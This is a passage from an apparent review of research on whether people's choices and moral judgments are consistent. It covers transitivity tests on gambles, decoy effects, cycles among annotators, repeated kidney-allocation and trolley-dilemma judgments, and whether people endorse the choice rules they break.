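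Tversky's test of weak stochastic transitivity mistakenly relied on the usual chi-square distribution, which doesn't apply when the best-fitting probabilities lie exactly on the limits that the condition sets. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this error, but their correction was conservative. A more exact method rejects weak stochastic transitivity for three people.

The triangle inequalities instead test whether a changing ranking could explain the choices. For the participant who chose *e* over *a* 85 percent of the time, the worst violations exceed the limit of 1 by 0.15, which is only about one standard error with 20 repetitions per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together and got a p-value of 0.34 for this person.

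A p-value that high means the data don't rule out a mixture of rankings, but it isn't evidence that the person has one. The Bayesian comparisons address this by measuring how well each model predicts the data relative to a model that allows any probabilities. More people fail these comparisons because the data can count against transitivity even when a conventional test would not reject it. Ranyard and colleagues found that both a transitive and an intransitive model fitted acceptably on conventional tests for four of the eight participants.

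### New data without screening

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, without screening them. The students chose between every pair in three sets of five gambles, 20 times each. One set updated Tversky's prizes for inflation, one had gambles with equal average winnings, and one offered prizes such as sandwiches, coffee and film rentals. Including practice rounds and distractors, each student made 818 choices.

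The choice proportions violated at least one triangle inequality in 18 of the 54 combinations of student and gamble set. Only two of the violations were statistically significant, both from the same student. Chance would produce about that many in 54 tests at the 5 percent level, even if everyone's choices came from a mixture of rankings.

The researchers also counted cycles within each student's first answers to all ten pairs, then within their second answers, and so on. Across the 18 students, 10.9 percent of triples were cyclic for the updated gambles, 11.5 percent for the gambles with equal average winnings, and 2.7 percent for the non-cash prizes. In the simple error model, these would correspond to error rates of roughly 12, 13 and 3 percent.

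Counting cycles and running the test can give opposite results for the same person. In the set with equal average winnings, one student produced cycles in 55 of 200 triples, slightly more than a coin flipper would, but passed the test with a p-value of 0.48. The student who failed the test produced only 46 cycles in that set and 29 with the updated gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that counting cycles is a poor way to diagnose intransitive preferences. That seems right, but the example also shows that their test is easy to pass. A mixture of rankings can fit the answers of a student who cycles as often as coin flips would, even though that student may have no ranking worth recovering.

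In simulations to estimate its power, the test rejected 77 percent of 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that violate the triangle inequalities. This figure doesn't cover people who choose by coin flip, or whose opposite preference cycles cancel out, because their choice probabilities satisfy the inequalities.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected to the method in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), which contrasts it with another way of treating noise, the true-and-error model. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that a person draws a ranking afresh for each choice. The true-and-error model assumes that a person has true preferences, which may be cyclic, and sometimes reports them wrongly. Researchers can then estimate the error rate by asking the same questions twice in a session, because a true preference should appear both times and an error usually should not.

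People who are indifferent between options can also produce cycles when they are forced to choose. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people state indifference. When two of them tried this in a related study, a mixture of rankings with ties also fitted the answers.

### Do some people have reliable cycles?

Ranyard and colleagues combined Tversky's experiment with four replications that used his gambles, adjusted for currency and inflation. Together these studies recruited 116 people, but 26 have no usable data because the original researchers screened them out. Models that violate weak stochastic transitivity best described 29 to 35 percent of the 116, depending on the statistical method. Models that violate the triangle inequalities best described 16 to 23 percent.

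These percentages assume that everyone who was screened out was transitive. In the three studies without screening, the first range becomes 31 to 40 percent of 77 people and the second 14 to 26 percent. The sample from Regenwetter and colleagues had unusually few violations, which helps explain their more sceptical conclusion. *Risky decision making* (2016) was similarly sceptical, noting that recent attempts had failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

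The best evidence that these patterns are more than sampling noise is that they are predictable. Ranyard and colleagues used separate choices by the same people to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity. An intransitive model best described about two-thirds of the 29 people they predicted would violate it, but only 4 or 5 of the 31 they predicted would not. Random errors would not carry over from one set of choices to another like this, but a stable mixture of rankings could, as it does for the adviser who teaches in different buildings.

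Cycles can also arise when people pick whichever lottery is more likely to pay more. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 on average, but A has a 5/9 chance of paying more than B, as does B of paying more than C, and C of paying more than A. Someone who follows this rule will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choice. Birnbaum has argued that transitive preferences could still explain the results if people's preferences vary and they also make errors.

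Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to try to distinguish true preferences from mistakes. People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so mistaken choices tend to be slow. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that A is truly preferred to B, on average, if people choose A more often than B in the decisions they make within a time limit, whatever that limit is. The result holds for many kinds of noise, as long as the noise averages to zero and stronger preferences lead to faster choices.

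The adviser's case shows how this method can distinguish a changing ranking from a true cycle. Suppose the places are equally spaced in her ranking each day. On two days she slightly prefers the alumni centre to the library, and on the third she strongly prefers the library. She would choose the library less often but faster, so the method would not show that she prefers the alumni centre.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments with gambles. One had 60 people who made 960 choices each, and the other had 30 people who saw each of ten pairs 20 times. The method could determine every preference in only 21 percent of possible cycles in the larger experiment and 54 percent in the smaller one. Of these, an average of 19 percent per person were truly cyclic in the larger experiment and 14 percent in the smaller one. Many people seemed to accept a series of small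 trades that they would not accept as one large trade.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles. Their theorem treats the observed proportions and response times as exact, but each comes from a limited number of repetitions. In one of their examples of a true cycle, a person picked one gamble over another 60 percent of the time, or 12 times out of 20. Someone choosing by coin flip would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The response-time condition makes a false result less likely but doesn't rule one out. The smaller experiment is also one of the five that Ranyard and colleagues analysed, so the two papers aren't fully independent evidence.

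A substantial minority of people seem to respond to gambles like Tversky's in a way that no single ranking describes, even allowing for noise. It is less clear whether they have cyclic preferences or several rankings. The researchers chose the gambles to provoke cycles, so such patterns are probably less common in ordinary comparisons.

### When another option changes the choice

Menus with more than two options allow another kind of contradiction. The principle of *independence of irrelevant alternatives* says that the choice between A and B should not depend on what else is available. Someone who picks A from a menu of A and B should not pick B when C is added. If a person's choices vary from one occasion to the next, the principle requires the odds of picking A rather than B to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to menus satisfies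 this principle, because it makes each option's probability proportional to a strength that does not depend on the other options.

People can violate the probabilistic version without being inconsistent. Suppose half of a group prefers a concert and half prefers a film. If the cinema adds an identical second screening, the film-goers may split evenly between the two. The odds of choosing the concert over the first screening then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, although nobody's ranking has changed.

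*Regularity* is the weaker requirement that adding an option never makes an existing option more popular. Every random utility model implies it, because anyone who ranks B first among three options also prefers it to each of the other two. If adding an option raises B's share, a mixture of fixed rankings can't explain the increase, however much people differ.

The *attraction effect* can violate regularity. Suppose room A costs €500 a month and is 40 minutes from work, while room B costs €700 and is 15 minutes away. A third room, the decoy, costs €720 and is 20 minutes away, so it is more expensive and farther from work than B, but closer to work than A. If adding the decoy raises B's share from 50 to 60 percent, at least 10 percent of people must have chosen B because of an option they didn't take.

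In the *compromise effect*, an option becomes more attractive because a new option makes it the middle one. Adding a room at €900, 5 minutes from work, might do this for B. Suppose A and B each had 50 percent of choices, and after the new room is added, 20 percent choose it, 30 percent choose A and 50 percent still choose B. The odds of choosing B over A have risen, but B's share has not. Stable rankings could therefore explain the numbers, if the people who chose the new room had previously preferred A to B.

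Researchers have studied the attraction effect since 1982, but they disagree about how widely it occurs. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) notes that the effect seemed large and easy to replicate until several studies from 2014 onwards cast doubt on its scope. A common concern is that experiments often describe options with a few numbers, while shoppers look at the products themselves.

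Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, tested how much presentation changes the effect. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before data collection, which makes it harder to publish only favourable results. Hasan and colleagues found a robust attraction effect across their conditions. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics, but not on whether the display grouped information by option or by attribute.

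Other attempts to find a decoy effect have failed. FORRT's replication record *Rhesus Monkeys Fall for the Decoy Effect in a Perceptual Discrimination Task* lists a 2025 study by Ibarra and Suri, who predicted a decoy effect in a perceptual task but found no reliable one. Perceptual tasks have a right answer, so this result is weaker evidence about preferences than about whether decoys bias judgment in general. Together, the results suggest that the effect is real in some settings but does not appear reliably in every menu.

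Most of this research compares the shares of people who choose each option, which doesn't show how many individuals contradict themselves. Butler and Pogrebna found systematic contradictions between choices from larger and smaller menus in their lottery experiment. But they designed the lotteries to make cycles likely, so their results don't show how common such contradictions are in general either.

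### Cycles among annotators

People who compare texts or AI outputs for a living could be tested in the same way. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes measuring an annotator's consistency by the share of triples that contain no cycle, which avoids having to ask the same questions again later. The paper doesn't apply this measure to real annotators, so it gives no estimate of how often they produce cycles.

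The proposed score is the observed share of consistent triples minus the share expected by chance, divided by one minus the share expected by chance. If annotators have to pick a winner, 75 percent of triples are expected to be consistent by chance. If they can also declare a tie, the expected share is 13 out of 27, or 48 percent. Amidei considers the measure unsuitable for forced choices because the chance level is so high. Forced choices can still be scored this way, but distinguishing a careful annotator from a careless one takes many triples.

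In the simple error model, the score for forced choices is (1 − 2*p*)², or 0.49 at an error rate of 15 percent. Asking every question twice and correcting for chance agreement would give the same score. The annotator would change their answer on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the repeated questions, which is twice the rate of cycles, so if 13 percent of triples are cyclic, about 25 percent of answers would change. Assuming that people err less on pairs that are further apart, errors of this kind can't be the whole explanation if cycles are more than half as common as changed answers.

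How annotators work can also hide cycles or create them. An annotator can't produce a cycle among three items if they rank the whole list or never see all three pairs. Amidei suggests skipping comparisons that earlier answers imply, which saves money but assumes the consistency that the measure is supposed to test. Vague instructions can create cycles even when annotators choose carefully, because someone asked for the better text might judge one pair by grammar and another by fluency.

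## Do people give the same moral judgment twice?

People usually give the same moral judgment twice, though less reliably when the case is hard. In studies that repeated moral questions over days or weeks, people reversed about one in seven of their judgments on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. When they chose which of two patients should get a kidney, they went against their usual answer up to 20 percent of the time. Some of these changes look like slips, and others look like a real change of mind.

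Asking the same question twice is the simplest test of consistency. It needs neither prices nor a third option to complete a cycle. It also detects changes over time that the other tests can miss, since someone whose ranking changes every week can answer without contradiction on any single day. But it doesn't detect cyclic preferences if someone gives the same cyclic answers every time.

Moral judgments bear more directly on values than purchases do. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that nobody criticizes a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next. But someone who calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday, without having learned anything new, seems inconsistent. If stable values such as honesty or fairness guide moral judgments, people should at least judge an identical case the same way a week later.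 Many philosophers also test moral theories against judgments about particular cases, and two incompatible judgments of the same act can't both be correct.

### Who should get the kidney?

In 2024, Boerstler and colleagues asked small groups of people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated the same comparisons in up to ten sessions. People changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time on comparisons that divided the participants, and almost never on uncontroversial ones.

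For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study on the same question. They described each patient by eight features, including life years gained, time on the waiting list, child dependents and past violent crimes. They repeated six comparisons twice in every session, shuffling the order of the features and the patients so that people would be less likely to remember them. In an easy comparison, one patient would gain 15 years of life and the other 10, but the second patient did better on all seven other features. In a hard comparison, each patient did better on four features.

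For each repeated comparison, the researchers computed

response stability = number of times the person gave their more frequent answer ÷ number of times they answered.

Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8, or 20 percent instability. Average instability ranged from about 6 to 20 percent and was highest for comparisons that involved more trade-offs.

Random answering would produce less than 50 percent instability on average, because even a person who flips a coin every time usually gives one answer more often than the other. With six to ten answers, the number participants gave, a coin flipper would average 34 to 38 percent. An instability of 20 percent is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to chance.

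Keswani and colleagues measured how hard each comparison was for each person by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that person's answers on the other comparisons. The model weights each feature and scores each patient by the weighted sum. A comparison counted as harder when the two patients' scores were closer. People were less stable on comparisons that were harder for them, and people who drew on more features were less stable overall. Longer response times were also associated with lower stability, but more weakly.

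Keswani and colleagues take these links as evidence that the instability is not just random noise, but the links with difficulty and response time don't establish that. In a Bradley–Terry model, all the variation is random, and answers still change most often when the two options have close scores. Close decisions also tend to take longer. The pattern does count against plain inattention, since someone who clicks without reading would be as unstable on easy comparisons as on hard ones.

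These figures come from a minority of the people who started. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 of those gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. People who return for several sessions of 60 comparisons may well be more careful than those who drop out. If so, the study understates how unstable people's choices are. The participants were also members of the public making hypothetical choices, and a doctor or committee deciding about real patients might be more or less consistent.

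### Do people's priorities drift?

Response stability covers only the six repeated comparisons. To find out whether people's priorities shifted more generally, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices on 10,000 random pairs of patients, and computed

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

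Two models that agree on 85 percent of the pairs, when chance alone would produce 50 percent, have a model stability of 0.7.

Someone whose priorities stayed the same could still get a low score. Each model estimates the weights of eight features from one session's answers, so occasional slips would make the models differ somewhat. But these errors shouldn't grow with the time between sessions. Model stability did fall as that time increased, which suggests some real drift, though the rank correlation was only −0.12 and the study lasted about two weeks at most.

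The researchers then divided the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Group | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | Little; they kept using many features |
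| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | Kept using many features and changed their weights |

The groups come from median splits, so about half the participants count as unstable on each measure, however stable they are overall. The table therefore shows how participants differ from each other and can't be used to estimate how many are unstable in an absolute sense.

Keswani and colleagues also trained AI models to predict people's choices. The models made more errors for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference in error rate was 16 percentage points for neural networks trained separately on each person's answers and 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers. The language model was less accurate than the individual networks in every group.

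Much of that gap would appear even if nobody's priorities ever changed. If someone departs from their usual answer 20 percent of the time at random, no model can predict more than 80 percent of their answers to that question. Errors that grow with time are better evidence that priorities drift. For people who were unstable on both measures, errors rose significantly after training on three of the four sessions tested. But the rise was slow. With models trained on the first session, the error rate rose by less than one percentage point each time the number of questions since training doubled.

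### Sacrificing one to save five

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which an agent can save five people by causing the death of one. In the best-known case, Footbridge, this means pushing someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it, then rated the same cases again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed. Another week later, 241 of them completed a third round. A reversal is a move from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other.

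| Dilemma | Reversed, first to second round | Reversed, second to third round | Correlation, first and second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 8% | 6% | 0.61 |
| Footbridge | 10% | 7% | 0.72 |
| Baby | 12% | 10% | 0.74 |
| Shark | 16% | 17% | 0.62 |
| Expedition | 16% | 15% | 0.66 |
| Gas | 20% | 16% | 0.55 |
| Average | 14% | 12% | 0.66 |

People reversed much less often than someone picking points on the scale at random, who would reverse 37 percent of the time. But few reversals don't always mean firm individual views. Transplant had the fewest reversals, yet its correlation was lower than Baby's. If nearly everyone is on the same side of a question, even people who answer carelessly will seldom switch sides.

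These percentages are on a different scale from the kidney figures because they compare just two answers. For a kidney comparison with 20 percent instability, two randomly chosen answers from the same person would differ at least 22 percent of the time. The hardest kidney comparisons therefore seem to have been less stable than any of the dilemmas.

The reversals came from many participants, not just a few careless ones. Between the first two rounds, 46 percent of participants reversed none of their six judgments, 33 percent reversed one and 16 percent reversed two. If everyone had the same 14 percent chance of reversing each judgment, the shares would be similar, at about 40, 40 and 16 percent. Most people seem to reverse a judgment now and then.

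Limited evidence suggests that judgments about trolley problems are about as stable as other moral judgments, even though the problems are strange. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared sacrificial dilemmas with two questionnaires about general moral statements and found similar stability on three measures. All of these judgments were answers to questions on a screen, and nobody in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study had to act on one. Their participants were mostly British women recruited online.

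Repeating a question in exactly the same form is also a lenient test of consistency, because someone could answer each form of a question the same way every week and still give answers that conflict across forms. *Moral preference reversals* reports six experiments with 719 people in which moral judgments depended on how the researchers asked. When people rated actions separately, they judged it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one person indirectly to save a few. When they saw both actions together, they judged the indirect killing worse.

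The order of questions can matter too. In *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, Faiciuc (2025) repeatedly gave 179 people a version of the bridge dilemma, raising and then lowering the number of lives at stake. Most gave the same answer throughout. About a quarter either changed their answer at some threshold or gave answers that depended on which numbers they had already seen. Only the second pattern is inconsistent, because a person can reasonably refuse to kill one to save five but agree to it to save a thousand.

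### Noise or a change of mind?

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in moral preferences from arbitrary ones. A change is legitimate if, for example, someone has thought more about the question or adopted a different value. It is arbitrary if it comes from tiredness, a lapse of attention or a cognitive bias. An AI system meant to follow a person's values should adapt to the legitimate changes and ignore the arbitrary ones.

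People can have legitimate reasons to change a moral judgment, as interviews about kidney allocation show. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which 20 people explained their reasoning, including on two comparisons that had drawn unstable answers in earlier work by Boerstler and colleagues. Four of the 20 changed their view of which features matter while explaining it. One had said that a patient's ability to work was irrelevant, then found that it influenced the decision "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because it might indicate quality of life after the transplant. Two others changed their minds about whether dependents should count. Six people were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients could change their answers.

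A survey would have recorded only which patient these people picked. Could a researcher tell a change of mind from a slip from choices alone?

Three answers to the same question help more than two in telling a lasting change of mind from a random slip. If one answer differs from the other two because the person changed their mind for good, it comes first or last, as in A, B, B. Random slips are equally likely to affect any of the three, so the odd answer comes in the middle a third of the time, as in A, B, A.

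Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's third round allows a version of this test. People who had reversed a judgment between the first and second rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it between the second and third. A second reversal returns a person to the side they started on, so many of the changes did not last. We would expect this if people had made slips or been undecided all along, though some participants may have made lasting changes.

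People's moral judgments can also become more consistent when they see the same cases again. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. The researchers added up the gaps between the paired answers to get an inconsistency score from 0 to 25. Among people who simply saw the cases again one at a time, the average score fell from 5.11 to 3.68. If people had kept making slips at the same rate, the average would have stayed the same. Either they were bringing their judgments into line with each other, or they were answering more carefully the second time.

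Repeated choices can show whether changes last and whether they go in a particular direction, but not whether they are legitimate. The kidney study's most stable participants used fewer and fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been working out what mattered most to them, or getting tired and saving effort. Both explanations predict the same choices, with a lasting change in one direction. But an AI system should follow the later answers if the participants were working out what mattered to them, and probably the earlier ones if they were getting tired.

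Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, faced a similar problem with people who rate chatbot answers. They examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as *non-attitudes*, where the person had no real opinion to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. The scores differed by 37 points on average for non-attitudes and 33 for constructed preferences, so the size of the gap could hardly distinguish the two. Ghafouri and colleagues relied on the content instead, reasoning that people can have a preference about an answer to a question about a role model but not about a greeting.

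When researchers ask people why their judgments changed, the answers explain only part of the instability. In the dilemma study, 16 percent of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one case after thinking about or discussing it. These participants accounted for only 19 percent of the reversals between the first two rounds, and some of them had not changed any of their ratings.

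## What does passing or failing a test say about a person's values?

Passing a test shows that some utility function fits a person's choices, but not where those choices came from. People can pass by sticking to an arbitrary first answer or by following a rule of thumb. Failing is also hard to interpret, because some people want to correct their contradictions when an experimenter points them out, while others keep their choices or had varied them on purpose.

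### Consistent prices from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for it, and either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $55.64 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.09.

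The students still agreed about which products were better. Nearly all valued the keyboard above a trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one. Average offers for the keyboard and the trackball at least tripled from the lowest fifth to the highest, but the ratio between them stayed fairly stable. In every fifth, the average offer for the keyboard was between 1.6 and 2.3 times the average offer for the trackball.

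A second experiment used an unpleasant noise, so that participants could sample exactly what they were pricing. After hearing 30 seconds of it, some of the 132 participants said whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. They all then named the payment they would need to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was about 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. A group that never saw a starting price asked for 44 cents.

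Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often have only a range of acceptable prices in mind. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine, and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If they agree to buy the ordinary wine for $25, they will also pay at least $25 for the rare one, because they know it is better. Someone who remembers all their earlier choices and keeps later ones consistent with them will never violate transitivity, even if the first choice was arbitrary. This person would pass a consistency test, but the utility function fitted to their choices would include a price that came from the experimenter.

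The effect may be weaker than these numbers suggest. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that the same manipulation had very weak effects on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for lotteries. But a consistency test couldn't detect the effect even if it were large. Not every inference from these choices is arbitrary, since the students' social security numbers affected what they would give up for either wine but hardly affected how they ranked the two.

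People may sometimes be unsure even whether they like or dislike something. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* reports three studies in which some people seemed not to know whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample.

### Rules that look like preferences

People can also be consistent because they follow a rule. Halevy and Mayraz (2022), in *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, asked participants to invest a budget in two, three or six imaginary companies. Each company was equally likely to be the single winner, and participants earned money for the shares they held in it. They made ten investments case by case and ten with a rule they had designed. For a final ten, they could choose either method.

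Two-thirds of participants chose the rule. The rule-making screen allowed only some of the possible portfolios, so a person with definite preferences among portfolios would almost certainly have done better deciding each case separately. Participants don't seem to have chosen the rule to save effort, because investing case by case took longer with six companies than with two, yet the rule was no more popular with six. The rule was also no more popular among people whose case-by-case choices had been less consistent, so a GARP test would not have identified who chose it.

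Only two of the available rules correspond to a simple utility function: putting everything into the cheapest company, and spending the same amount on each. Of those who chose the rule, 28 percent used one of these two.

A rule can pass the test without its author ever having weighed one outcome against another. Suppose an investor with two companies to choose from always buys equal numbers of shares, unless one company's shares cost more than twice as much as the other's, in which case they buy only the cheaper ones. These are exactly the choices of someone who maximizes

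payoff if the better outcome happens + 2 × payoff if the worse outcome happens.

With 12 to spend and prices of 1 and 1.5, the investor buys 4.8 shares of each company, which scores 4.8 + (2 × 4.8) = 14.4. Buying only the cheaper shares would score 12. At prices of 1 and 3, buying equally would give 3 shares of each and score only 9, while buying only the cheaper shares would still score 12. An analyst would conclude that the investor cares twice as much about bad outcomes as about good ones, but the investor may just have thought it sensible to stop buying equally once one share cost twice as much as the other.

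The two explanations fit the same investments but can predict different choices elsewhere. Halevy and Mayraz suggest that a person who has been choosing among companies like these may go back to buying equal quantities when dividing money between a safe asset and a risky one. The utility function recovered from the earlier choices might predict a quite different division.

Someone who follows a rule can still have values. Halevy and Mayraz compare rule-following to deontological ethics, which judges acts by whether they follow moral rules rather than by their consequences. Someone who always splits money equally with a stranger may be acting on a principle of fairness, in which case the rule describes their values better than a utility function does. But even if they split the money equally every time, we wouldn't know whether they would do the same if the stranger were much richer.

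### Consistency depends on the aim

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that no set of choices is inconsistent in itself. Two statements contradict each other if they can't both be true, but choices are neither true nor false. To call two choices inconsistent, an observer has to assume something about what the person was trying to achieve.

One of his examples is a dinner guest who would like an apple. If only one is left, the guest takes nothing. If there are two, the guest takes one. Adding the second apple reverses the guest's choice between taking the first apple and taking nothing, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Yet the guest has the same aim in both cases, to have an apple without taking the last one. Extra options can also give the chooser information. Someone might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but go home if the acquaintance offers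 a choice of tea or cocaine.

The guest's choices are consistent if we treat taking the last apple as a different act from taking one of two. But to choose that description, the observer needs to know that the guest cares about politeness. Without some limit on which differences count, no choices could ever conflict, because no two situations are exactly alike.

Sen's point also applies to people who pass the test. A person who always picked the option they valued less would never produce a cycle, because their choices would consistently follow the reverse of their own ranking.

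The argument is weaker when the options are gambles for small amounts of money, because taking the last gamble isn't rude. If people contradict themselves when choosing between gambles, the experimenter can also ask whether they meant to.

### Do people stand behind their violations?

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The six rules included transitivity, stochastic dominance and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Participants saw each rule as a diagram with coloured circles in place of the gambles.

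If a participant selected a rule, the computer could apply it to their later choices. For example, if they selected transitivity and then chose gamble A over B and B over C, the computer could choose A over C for them and pay out the result. Participants who didn't select the rule would make that last choice themselves.

On average, about 85 percent of people selected each rule. To check that people weren't just agreeing with the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that chose C over A in the same situation. Only 11 percent selected these.

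Participants then chose among gambles designed to provoke violations. Wanting to follow a rule made no clear difference to whether they followed it. People who had selected a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, participants saw each rule they had selected next to the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

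| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the same answer to the same question | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence (a version of independence) | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
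| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The overall figure of 47 percent depends heavily on the mix of rules, because dominance accounts for two-fifths of the violations. Across the other five rules combined, people changed their choices about 60 percent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret these changes as corrected mistakes, since people had more information when they revised than when they first chose. They suspect that tiredness explains some of the violations people did not revise.

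In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time. To allow for a general tendency to go along with rules, they tested whether people were more willing to change their choices to fit a rule than to fit its opposite. The difference was statistically reliable only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. That doesn't show that violations of the other rules were intentional. For the rule about giving the same answer twice, for example, there were only seven violations of the opposite rule to compare with.

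They then tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives on 451 new participants online. People again corrected more violations of the rule than of its opposite, but on average they corrected only 21 percent of the former and 7 percent of the latter. Just over half of the participants had selected the opposite rule, which suggests that many didn't understand the rules or weren't paying attention.

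Violations of independence are harder to dismiss as mistakes. Bayle and colleagues cite experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which people heard explicit arguments for the axiom and kept violating it. They may not have understood how it applied to their gambles, or they may have rejected it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that if people regard their violations as rational, expected utility may be the wrong standard for judging their choices.

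A revised choice isn't always better considered than the original. In an online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave a test of cognitive reflection, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop the axiom (36 versus 17 percent). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and switched them all to follow it. That person may have discovered a mistake, or may have been glad to have a rule for settling a question they had no firm view on.

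### Different answers on purpose

Some people seem to want both of the answers they give to a repeated question, though the previous section treated the less frequent answer as a departure from the usual one. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave people the same choices between gambles several times. When the repetitions were far apart and unannounced, 90 percent of participants varied their answers to at least one question. They then asked each question three times in a row, having told participants in advance, and 71 percent still gave different answers to the same question.

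Forgetting can't explain why participants changed their answers when the same question was repeated in a row, and most people's tastes are unlikely to change within a few seconds. In a final questionnaire, 79 percent of those who changed their answers this way said they did it deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. They did it almost only on questions where neither gamble was clearly better. For some questions, participants could also pay a small fee to have a simulated coin flip decide, and 29 percent did so at least once.

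Since only one randomly selected round counted for payment, answering A, A and B amounts to playing A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. A person who maximizes expected utility can't gain from this, because a mixture is never better than the better of the two gambles. But mixing can make sense for someone who is unsure how to weigh risks and wants to avoid the worst case. Suppose A is worth 10 under one way of weighing risks and 4 under another, while B is worth 4 under the first and 10 under the second. An even mixture is worth about 7 under both. In the data, people who varied their answers were also more likely to violate expected utility in the way Allais described.

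A researcher who assumes that the variation is noise would misread these answers. Using the Bradley–Terry model, they would interpret two choices of A and one of B as a moderate preference for A, with some randomness. But if the person was hedging, they wanted the mixture, and none of the choices was a mistake.

Some people also vary their answers to repeated questions that don't involve gambles. In short follow-up experiments that asked one question three times, 34 percent varied their answers about receiving money at different dates, and 42 percent did so about dividing money between participants.

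Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data don't exclude every random utility model. They assume that a person's utility stays fixed while the same question is asked three times in a row, but someone whose utility fluctuated even then could give the same answers. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney describes an experiment designed to separate several explanations for why people choose mixtures, and reports that randomness in choice explained most of these choices. A real taste for mixtures, or the lack of any ranking between the options, explained only a small share. So it remains unclear how much of the variation people intend.

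### Violations as misjudged trade-offs

Another possibility is that people know what they want but misjudge the trade-offs they face. *Relaxed Optimization* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020) measures how large the misjudgment would have to be to explain their choices.

If milk costs twice as much as rice, another litre of milk costs two kilos of rice. A shopper who buys some of each and is maximizing utility should be willing to give up exactly two kilos for the last litre. Economists call this amount the *marginal rate of substitution*. It should equal the price ratio, but de Clippel and Rozen allow it to be off by a limited factor:

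1 − *ε* ≤ marginal rate of substitution ÷ price ratio ≤ 1/(1 − *ε*).

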